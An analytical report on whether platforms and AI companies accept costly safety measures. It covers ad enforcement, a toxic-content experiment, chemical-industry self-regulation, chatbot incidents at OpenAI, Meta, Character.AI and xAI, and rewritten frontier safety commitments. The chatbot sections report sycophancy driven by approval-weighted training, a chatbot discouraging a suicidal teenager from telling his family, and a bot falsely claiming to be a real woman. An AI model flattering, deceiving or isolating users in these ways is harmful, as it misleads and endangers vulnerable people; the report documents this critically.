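Taiwan is also the best example of full compliance following a sanction larger than the profit at stake. Pornhub is also a fairly good example, since it faced losing most card payments. These are only two cases, though. A worldwide rule would also leave Meta nowhere else to show the blocked ads, so regulators might need a larger threat to get the same result.

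X is the clearest exception. It lost far more advertising revenue than it would have spent to keep its safety staff, and it still refused to restore its old policies. A sanction works only if the people in charge want to avoid it more than they dislike the safety measure it is meant to enforce. The amount a company pays also may not reflect the threat it faced. Meta has paid Taiwan very little in fines, and it settled the states' claims about teenagers for a small fraction of what the states had sought.

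Enforcement often weakened when politics shifted. Meta ended fact-checking and YouTube relaxed its moderation in the weeks around Donald Trump's return to office. A loss of public attention explains less of the weakening, because YouTube kept demoting conspiracy videos after criticism faded, and Meta disbanded its China team about a year before the public learned it had existed.

### What it costs to hide toxic posts

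Outsiders usually have to rely on a company's own tests to learn what a safety measure costs. For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues instead recruited 742 users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube who agreed to install a browser extension on their computers. The extension changed what these users saw without the platforms' help.

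For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Then, for six weeks, it hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group without telling them when the hiding began. The researchers considered a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough that it might make someone leave a discussion. Software predicted what fraction of human raters would call each item toxic, and the extension hid any item for which that fraction was above 0.3. This removed 7% of the posts, comments and replies on people's screens and cut the average toxicity of what they saw by 73%.

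People then used the platforms less. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9.2%. People saw 27% fewer ads on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Using typical ad prices, the researchers estimated that the two companies lost $440 in total over the six weeks, or about 60 cents per participant.

That sum is small because the extension covered only computer browsers, where participants saw fewer than ten Facebook ads a day. The loss could still be large as a share of revenue. If Facebook's revenue fell by even a tenth as much as the number of ads did, it would drop 2.7%, which is 18 times the limit Meta later set on revenue losses from the work of its team vetting suspicious advertisers. The loss might be smaller, since advertisers may pay more per ad when fewer ads are shown or when the ads appear beside more pleasant posts.

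Some of the lost time went to competitors. Participants spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other websites, an increase of 22%, mainly on social media such as Reddit. A platform that removes toxic content when its rivals don't therefore loses some users to them, and a rule covering all platforms should cost each one less. Posts written by participants with cleaner feeds were also less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter. This benefits other users, but the platform may not earn anything from it.

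People may have used the platforms less because they enjoyed them less, in which case hiding the posts did not benefit them. To investigate, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran a survey experiment with 4,120 other people. Those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments, though they earned nothing extra for doing so. But there was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further hateful posts than to read neutral ones, which suggests they found the hateful posts unpleasant. Merely profane posts had no such effect, and people found them more entertaining than cleaner versions. So engagement is a poor measure of what people like, but a filter that removes profane posts along with hateful ones will also remove things they enjoy.

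The experiment lasted six weeks, which is too short to find out whether people would eventually stay longer on a more pleasant site, as Gowder's argument about self-control predicts. The platforms' ranking systems did not adjust to the hidden posts, whereas a company making the change itself could look for other posts to hold people's interest. The extension may also have put people off by slowing the page down. AEA RCT Registry's *Perception of browser extension* (2026) describes a follow-up trial to check this, though based on a pilot, the researchers expect that the delay made no difference.

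### Responsible Care and the chemical industry

The chemical industry provides evidence about self-regulation that doesn't depend on leaked documents. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and turned the public against chemical companies in general. The industry's main American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a program that every member had to adopt. Its codes included more than 100 management practices but set no targets for pollution. One of the association's board members called its approach to enforcement a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members assessed their own progress, and the association had expelled nobody for falling short.

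King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, using emissions data that US law required plants to report. Their sample covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of a very dangerous substance counted up to 5,000 times as much as a pound of a fairly harmless one. Then they calculated

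relative emissions = actual emissions − emissions predicted from the plant's size and sector

This lets a large plant count as clean if it pollutes less than others of its kind.

Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. Members improved no faster than non-members, and in some models they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was not statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies or plants, so it's safer to conclude that the program had no visible benefit than that it did harm. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would make them look dirtier.

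The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, so someone who looked only at members could easily have credited Responsible Care with the reduction. Membership may even have protected weak performers by making it harder for outsiders to tell them apart from companies making a real effort.

The program required outside certification from 2005, but this did not clearly solve the problem. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants and found no statistically discernible effect on emissions on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents. Both studies could have missed a modest benefit, but certification evidently did not have a large effect.

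Self-regulation had better results in nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American operators created an institute to inspect their plants. The institute twice passed its findings to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Cusumano and colleagues add that nuclear operators were few and similar, so they could watch one another more easily than chemical companies could. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King later concluded that effective programs need both impartial checks and outside pressure.

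### Acting early to forestall a law

Companies sometimes regulate themselves because they expect the government to regulate them if they don't. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (1998), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modeled this in three stages. Companies first decide how much to reduce pollution voluntarily. Consumers see this and decide whether to campaign for a law, which the companies would lobby against. Finally, the companies produce and sell their goods under whatever rules are then in place.

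In simplified form, consumers campaign only if

B(law) − K > B(voluntary)

where B is the benefit they get from each level of protection and K is the cost of organizing and lobbying. Suppose that a law would be worth $100 million to consumers and a campaign would cost them $40 million. The companies can head off the campaign with voluntary measures worth $60 million. If a campaign would cost $100 million or more, they needn't do anything. If it would cost only $5 million, they have to offer almost as much as the law would, and may prefer to take their chances with the legislature.

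Companies also have to share the cost of self-regulation. Each would rather let its competitors bear it, so an industry that can't coordinate will sometimes face a law that its companies could have prevented by acting together.

Maxwell and colleagues tested the model on releases of 17 toxic chemicals across US states from 1987 to 1992. Releases fell by 40%, although the researchers describe these chemicals as unregulated at the time. They used per-capita membership of two conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases per dollar of goods shipped, as the model implies. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because they predicted membership partly from education and voting, which could affect pollution in other ways.

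In the model, voluntary action can leave both companies and consumers better off than a political fight, since consumers avoid the cost of campaigning. But this depends on two assumptions that often fail for platforms. The first is that consumers can see what the companies have done, which Meta made harder when it cleaned up its ad searches in Japan. The second is that the companies can't undo it. A platform can reverse a ranking change far more easily than a factory can remove new equipment, so it may prevent a law by acting voluntarily and later reverse what it did.

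Cusumano and colleagues draw much of their evidence for the value of outside threats from other media. Hollywood adopted a production code in 1930 but enforced it loosely until Catholic campaigners threatened boycotts. The industry then introduced $25,000 fines, and by 1945 its censors oversaw 95% of American films. Video game companies created a ratings board after senators threatened legislation in 1993, and the board can fine companies up to $1 million for misleading it.

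By contrast, the tobacco industry's voluntary limits on advertising in the 1960s had so little effect that the average teenager still saw more than 100 cigarette ads a month. The companies offered to stop broadcast advertising only when regulators were planning tougher rules, and Congress banned it anyway. The likely reason for the difference is that an age rating lets a company keep selling the product, whereas fewer cigarette ads would mean fewer sales. Commercial pressure also affects ratings. PG-13 films, which children can see without an adult, bring in the most money and have become steadily more violent.

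If competition makes self-regulation expensive, one answer is to let companies act together. Maxwell and colleagues favor this, but US competition law can prevent it. Minow and Minow describe how, in the early 1960s, the government blocked broadcasters' plan to limit the number of ads per hour. X also used competition law against advertisers' shared safety standards. Companies can also cooperate to avoid obligations. Meta worked with Google to present a "united front" on Hong Kong's undemanding anti-scam charter, according to Carrier Management. Google said it had joined voluntarily, to benefit customers.

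### Objections to the evidence

Four of the six rows in the table concern Meta, and so do most of the internal documents. Meta may have been unusually reluctant to accept costs, or just unusually prone to leaks. We therefore can't tell from its record how platforms in general behave, and Google's decision to verify advertisers suggests that companies with similar business models can choose differently. The evidence that the underlying conflict extends beyond Meta is better, because participants in the toxic-content experiment also saw fewer ads on Twitter.

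The cases also became public mostly because something had gone wrong, so they are almost useless for estimating how often platforms refuse to act. Suppose a company considers 1,000 costly safety measures, adopts 700 and rejects 300. If the public hears about one in ten rejections but only one in a hundred adoptions, it will know of 30 rejections and 7 adoptions. Rejections will seem to make up 81% of the company's decisions instead of 30%. Comparisons within a single case are more reliable. The way cases become public doesn't easily explain why Meta verified advertisers in Taiwan but not in most other countries, or why it adopted stricter defaults for teenagers only after losing in court.

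A company may also reject a measure for good reasons. The measure might block innocent users, suppress legitimate speech or address a harm that isn't real. This objection is strongest for the news feed, where Facebook's staff had to judge political posts and later experiments found no effect on polarization. It is much weaker for scam ads, which few people defend as valuable speech. Meta could still block honest advertisers by mistake, but a limit designed to protect them would count only the honest advertisers it blocked. Meta's 0.15% ceiling also counted revenue from scammers, so protecting honest businesses can't fully explain it.

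Finally, successful enforcement is mostly invisible, because users don't see the scams and abuse that a platform removes in advance. Meta said it had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners in 18 months, usually before anyone saw them, according to the Reuters articles collected by The Pulitzer Prizes. Judging platforms only by what gets through therefore underestimates how much safety work they do. But much of that work pays for itself, so it isn't evidence of what a company will do when the next improvement would cost it money.

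Research on chemical plants is less vulnerable to these problems because the law made companies report their emissions whether or not anything had gone wrong. Outsiders have no comparable record of the safety measures that platforms consider, adopt and reject.

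## Consumer chatbots: engagement and safety at OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and xAI

AI companies publish no such record either, but lawsuits and reporting have revealed how four of them handled safety problems with their chatbots. Chatbots are the AI products most like social media, because hundreds of millions of people use them, many without paying, and the companies track how often people come back.

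A social network mostly shows what its users wrote, whereas a chatbot company's own software produces the words. Section 230 doesn't protect a company from liability for content it helped to develop, so it may not cover chatbots. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, called the question unsettled, according to Reuters articles collected by The Pulitzer Prizes. Chatbot companies therefore probably face a higher chance of a penalty (p) than Facebook did over its news feed.

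### ChatGPT's flattering update

In April 2025 OpenAI was preparing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers made many versions, kept the few that scored best on intelligence and safety tests, and tried those on some users. Four employees told the New York Times that people preferred a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*).

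The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also tried HH and thought it felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI released it anyway. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says it trusted the positive results from users over its testers' subjective doubts, and that this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI also says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them. But three employees told the Times that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be accurate if staff discussed it without reporting it as a formal test result. OpenAI did not require new versions to pass a sycophancy test before launch, although its competitor Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

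The flattery came from the way OpenAI trained the model. In this stage of training, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them on several measures, and software adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. In simplified form,

score = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

where w is the weight given to users' approval. Suppose someone asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer gets 8 for quality and 5 for approval, and a flattering answer gets 5 and 9. If w is 0.2, the honest answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If w is 0.5, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5. OpenAI's real scoring is more complicated, and it thinks several changes contributed, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

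OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. Users immediately complained about the model's absurd praise, and by Sunday the company had decided to withdraw the update. Staff changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such problems, even if user tests looked good.

People were mocking the product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to act quickly. Its choice of replacement is better evidence of its priorities. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, even though Sam Altman, its chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, were too sycophantic. It chose GG over an older version because the older one would have been worse at math, science and coding. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's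 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Suicides, lawsuits and a safer model

Some OpenAI staff had worried about emotional dependence on chatbots since 2020, when the companion app Replika was using the company's technology. Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

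In March 2025, Altman and other leaders began receiving strange emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to investigate. That month a California teenager named Adam Raine began talking with ChatGPT about suicide. It sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family. He died in April, and his parents sued OpenAI in August.

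By November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. The Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. Some of the 50 might have had a crisis anyway, so it is hard to say how much harm the chatbot caused. But OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, the kind a person in crisis is likely to have.

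OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, though this may be partly because lonely people use ChatGPT more. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of its 800 million weekly users (560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% (1.2 million) showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These figures indicate how many vulnerable people use ChatGPT, but without a comparison group they don't show how many it made worse.

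In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as its default model. GPT-5 was less flattering and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found it better at detecting mental health problems, although it still missed harmful patterns that developed over many exchanges. OpenAI also added reminders to take breaks and alerts to parents if a child planned self-harm. The company said it would send conversations showing acute distress to models that follow mental health guidelines more reliably, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*.

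Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and that they had lost a friend. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. He said OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

OpenAI has not published how the change affected usage, so Turley's message is the best available evidence that it was costly. GPT-5 may be a modest case of costly self-regulation, since OpenAI released it before the Raine family sued. But OpenAI also wanted to sell a more capable model, and the emails and the April embarrassment had given it reason to expect trouble. It also did not accept the loss for long, and within about two months it was letting users choose a friendlier personality.

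Altman also announced in October that verified adults would be able to have erotic conversations, and said OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world". Microsoft is one of OpenAI's largest investors, but its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said the company would not offer "simulated erotica", according to eWEEK's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors* (2025). OpenAI had planned to introduce the feature in December 2025, but postponed it to improve its age checks. It began rolling out new age-verification technology in January 2026, Fortune (2026) reported.

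The same month, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and cheapest paid plan. It said it would not show ads to users it believed were under 18 or beside conversations about topics such as mental health. These limits keep ads away from some vulnerable people, but advertising still gives OpenAI the same incentive as a social network to increase the time people spend on its product, whereas subscribers pay the same monthly fee however much they use it.

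### Meta's rules for romantic chats with children

Meta released companion chatbots in early 2024. That January, its head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic chats with characters under 18. Its global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed. According to a colleague's message from February, Zuckerberg also agreed and wanted to block sexually explicit conversations for at least younger teenagers.

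Zuckerberg was more permissive on other points. A summary of a meeting that month recorded that he wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March, an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for letting parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing Zuckerberg's decision. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes these messages, which became public in New Mexico's case against Meta. Zuckerberg wrote none of them, and Meta accused the state of cherry-picking.

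Meta had a commercial reason to resist limits. Zuckerberg has said that most people have fewer friends than they would like, which makes digital companions a potentially huge market. Two people told Reuters that he scolded managers in meetings in 2024 for introducing companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions had made the chatbots boring. Nick Clegg, then Meta's policy chief, worried that sexual conversations would become teenagers' main use of the companions and predicted an "inevitable societal backlash". His objection was both moral and commercial, because a backlash would threaten R, the revenue at risk.

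Meta set limits for its chatbots in a document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its legal, public policy and engineering staff approved the document, as did its chief ethicist. The standards prohibited chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

Meta deleted that rule in August 2025, after Reuters asked about it. Spokesman Andy Stone said the examples were erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies. It is harder to believe that everyone who approved the standards overlooked a general rule about romance with children than that they missed a bad example in such a long document, especially as outsiders were already asking questions. Senator Edward J. Markey's office had written to Zuckerberg about AI chatbots in September 2023.

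Meta then tightened its rules for teenagers in stages. In October 2025, it announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to turn off one-on-one chats with AI characters. Staff had asked for a very similar control at least 19 months earlier. On January 23, 2026, before the parental controls were ready, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to the characters worldwide until it finished a new version. The suspension would also cover users whom its software judged to be teenagers despite their stated age. The announcement came days before the New Mexico trial, so a wish to look better in court may also have influenced the timing.

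Teenagers kept access to Meta's general AI assistant. In July 2026 the company announced that it would alert parents if a teenager's conversations suggested a risk of suicide (ABC News, *Meta says it will alert parents if teen AI chats suggest suicide*, 2026). In October it began showing parents the topics their children had asked the assistant about, but not the conversations, according to *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026).

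Meta did much less for adults. In March 2025, Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had suffered a stroke, set off to meet "Big sis Billie", a flirtatious chatbot Meta had created. It had repeatedly assured him that it was a real woman and had given him an address. He fell on the way and died three days later. In August 2025, Meta's standards still allowed romantic role-play with adults and did not prohibit chatbots from claiming to be human.

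### Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors

Character.AI lets users create and talk to fictional characters. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide minutes after talking to one. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October, and on the same day it announced measures to stop minors from having sexual conversations with its characters. Two Texas families also sued, alleging that a chatbot had told one of their children to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time.

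On October 29, 2025, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for everyone under 18 by November 25. Until then, it would limit minors to two hours a day and gradually reduce the limit. It also introduced new age checks (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*).

The ban on chats for under-18s removed the main thing teenagers did on Character.AI. They could still make videos and stories with characters, but chief executive Karandeep Anand acknowledged that users spent a "much smaller percentage" of their time on these, according to *Character ai under 18 chat ban*. *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users* reports that the company had about 20 million monthly users, fewer than 10% of whom said they were under 18. The true share was probably higher, because teenagers often lie about their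 age online.

eWEEK reports that Character.AI was on track for revenue of about $50 million a year. If minors brought in revenue in proportion to their numbers, losing all of them would cost up to $5 million a year. It might cost less, since teenagers are less likely to pay for subscriptions, or more if many had given a false age or would have become paying adults. Either way, this was a large sacrifice for a company of its size.

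Character.AI's ban probably still wasn't costly self-regulation. It could prevent new lawsuits, though it couldn't undo the existing ones. One more suit a year with an even chance of costing $20 million would mean an expected annual loss of $10 million, twice the estimated loss of revenue from the ban. The Federal Trade Commission was also investigating Character.AI and several larger companies, and California had just passed a law on chatbots. The day before the announcement, senators introduced a bill to ban companion chatbots for minors. If the bill had passed quickly, Character.AI would have given up only a few months of revenue by acting first.

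Anand disputed this account. He told TIME that the lawsuits had nothing to do with the timing, and that new research on sycophancy had persuaded him that long conversations might be unhealthy for children. He also told Metz, in a Bloomberg interview, that the company would eventually have made the change anyway. But Nolan reports that Character.AI cited regulators' questions as one reason. Anand may well have been sincere, since he accepted that some users would leave. With so much outside pressure, though, we can't tell from the decision what he would have done without it.

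He also supported the Senate bill, because he feared that teenagers would move to less careful competitors. A ban covering all companies would protect those teenagers and reduce Character.AI's competitive disadvantage. He did not rule out bringing chat back for minors once the technology improved.

Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but said it left in place the design features that make children and adults emotionally dependent. She also worried about children who would suddenly lose a chatbot they relied on.

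### Grok's sexualized images

In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real people. Many asked it to show women in bikinis or transparent clothing, and some of the pictures were of children. Grok posted the altered images in public replies. xAI owned X at the time, so the same company made and distributed the images.

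On January 9, 2026, X restricted Grok's image tools on the site to paying subscribers. Fewer people could then make such pictures there, and those who did were easier to identify from their payment details. But X would also earn money from those who continued, much as Meta did when it charged suspected scammers more for ads. People could still make images for free in the separate Grok app.

Governments were not satisfied. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and on January 12 Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced another investigation two days later. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, even for subscribers, and would block users from generating such images in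 places where they were illegal. The European Commission opened its own case later that month.

X had kept its looser moderation despite losing much of its advertising, but it changed Grok within days of governments acting. One reason may be that a country can block a service completely. Musk may also have cared less about this feature than about political speech. The geographical limit also suggests that the law mattered.

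### How quickly the companies acted

| Episode | First clear warning | Commercial reason to disregard it | Main action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's April update | Testers' doubts, April 2025 | Test users returned more often | Rollback from April 28 | Days |
| ChatGPT and vulnerable users | Emails to Altman, March 2025 | Recent updates had increased use | Less flattering default model, August 2025 | 5 months |
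| Meta's AI characters | Safety staff's objections, January 2024 | A large potential market for companions | Suspended teenagers' access, January 2026 | 24 months |
| Character.AI | Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | Chat was the main product | Announced end of open-ended chat for minors, October 2025 | 12 months |
| Grok's images | Public complaints, late December 2025 | Image tools attract users and subscribers | Limits on editing real people for all users, January 14, 2026 | About two weeks |

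The companies responded fastest to the two problems that anyone could see. ChatGPT's users posted examples of its flattery, and Grok published its images on X. Both problems were also fairly easy to fix, since OpenAI could restore an earlier version and X could block a type of request. The other three problems developed in private conversations, and outsiders learned about them mainly from bereaved families, lawsuits and leaked rules.

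Companies can find such problems sooner if they look for them. When people first wrote to Altman in March 2025, OpenAI's investigators were searching for fraud, foreign influence and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress. OpenAI now searches for discussions of suicide and self-harm, so the company will find it harder to say it didn't know about these problems.

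## AI developers' written safety commitments: which were kept and which were rewritten

The chatbot companies mostly acted after someone had been hurt or embarrassed. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, have also made written commitments about how they will handle dangers that have not appeared yet. Anyone can compare successive versions of these commitments, but checking whether a company keeps them is much harder.

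### The White House and Seoul commitments

In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. Their promises included attacking their own models to find dangerous behavior (red-teaming), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, publishing reports on what their models can do, and protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The commitments carried no penalties for breaking them, and nobody was assigned to monitor compliance.

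At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks, which tie a model's capabilities to required safeguards. They also said they would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds that each company set for itself.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored the sixteen companies that had signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator that its own publications, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met. OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 76.7%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

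The companies scored lowest on securing model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, which is impossible if eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. The companies averaged 34.4% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Every company reported its models' capabilities, which is also a way to advertise them. The average for labeling AI-generated audio and images was 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produce either, so they didn't break the commitment.

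This looks like the platforms' habit of choosing cheap safeguards, but secrecy could explain some of it, since describing security in detail may help thieves. In Miller (2024), *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, companies said they were taking extra measures against insider threats. Wang and colleagues found public evidence of an insider threat program only at Anthropic. Both accounts may be accurate, because the companies had promised to publish evidence for only one of the eight commitments.

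The scores therefore don't prove whether a company kept its word or behaved well. Meta, for example, got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse. The scores also don't show what the companies would have done if they had promised nothing. An outside audit would help establish what the companies did, but Miller notes that none of them mentioned one.

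### Late safety reports

The promise to publish safety reports is the easiest to check, because models and reports both have release dates. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it called its most intelligent model, on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a safety report until April 16. Google described the March release as experimental, although the public could use it. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report about six weeks later.

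OpenAI published no such report for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. This is a better defense than Google's, since the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already available, but it relies on the company's own description of its product. A developer spends very little on writing a report but can lose several weeks of sales by holding back a finished model until the report is ready, in a market where competitors frequently release new models.

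### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It consisted of if-then rules. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, Anthropic wrote that the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the safeguards aren't ready.

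Anthropic kept an important part of this promise. In May 2025 it applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, even though it wasn't sure its new model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic (2026) says it could do this at a reasonable cost, and that higher levels might require security no company can achieve alone.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy and replaced the general promise to pause with narrower ones. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version from July, promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations:

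- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It will then delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies to a close race in which one competitor is careless, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for. Under the policy, however, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. In November 2026 it paused general releases of new frontier models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

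Anthropic said it made the change because governments had acted slowly, tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and a careful developer that paused alone might leave the least careful ones to set the pace. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider.

Invented numbers can illustrate Anthropic's argument about pausing alone. Suppose four developers each serve a quarter of the market. The careful one creates 1 unit of risk and the others create 2 units each, for a total of 7. If the careful developer pauses and its customers all move to the others, the total rises to 8. But this assumes the danger comes from how many people use each model. If it comes mainly from each company's work on more powerful models, the pause cuts the total to 6, and might cut it further if competitors then feel less pressure to hurry.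 Anthropic's argument is plausible, but it depends on how competitors would respond, which nobody knows.

### Similar clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already made some of their promises depend on what competitors did. OpenAI introduced its Preparedness Framework in December 2023. In April 2025, OpenAI added to the framework that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

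OpenAI made this change shortly before its requirements became more demanding. In July 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent, it treated a model as having "High" biological capability for the first time and applied the required safeguards. So OpenAI kept the promise when it first mattered, despite the new clause.

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it in February 2025. In the revised version, Google said its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones, because society would be protected only if they all did. Anthropic made a similar argument a year later. But a September 2025 revision extended Google's framework to cover models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

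### Learning from experience or avoiding a cost?

A company may rewrite a safety commitment because it has learned something. Nobody in 2023 could have specified the right safeguards for models that did not yet exist, and Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise its policy. A company may also drop a commitment because it has become expensive. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments.

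A company may rewrite a safety commitment because it has learned that the safeguard is useless or because keeping the commitment would hurt its business. A change made just before the commitment would have applied suggests the second reason, though a company also learns most about a safeguard when it is preparing to use it. Evidence that the company still thinks the safeguard is necessary also suggests the second reason, because a company that has learned a safeguard is useless should stop recommending it to everyone else.

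| Change | Date | When the old wording mattered | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic tests its models every six months instead of every three | October 2024 | It had just missed a deadline by three days | Frequent deadlines led to rushed tests |
| Anthropic drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance | March 2025 | About two months before it first applied ASL-3 | Dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat levels |
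| OpenAI allows itself to respond to riskier competitors | April 2025 | Three months before its first "High" biological safeguards | Competitors could change the overall risk |
| Anthropic excludes more insiders from its ASL-3 security standard | May 14, 2025 | Eight days before it applied the standard | Theft by insiders adds little to the risks at this level |
| Anthropic narrows its promise to pause | February 2026 | Less than nine months before it met a related threshold | Pausing alone might not make the world safer |

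The change to the testing schedule looks like learning. Anthropic admitted the missed deadline, and three days made little difference to anyone's safety.

The change on insiders is more suspicious. The old standard explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that people seeking biological weapons were more likely to trick the model into helping them than to steal it. This argument is about the danger itself and may be right, but it would be more convincing if Anthropic had made it months earlier, before it had to meet the standard.

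The promise to pause is the most important case, but its timing is harder to interpret. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was "becoming increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Crossing it would mainly have required Anthropic to argue in writing that the models were unlikely to pursue harmful goals of their own. Anthropic was already publishing such arguments voluntarily, so it probably wasn't about to face a compulsory pause.

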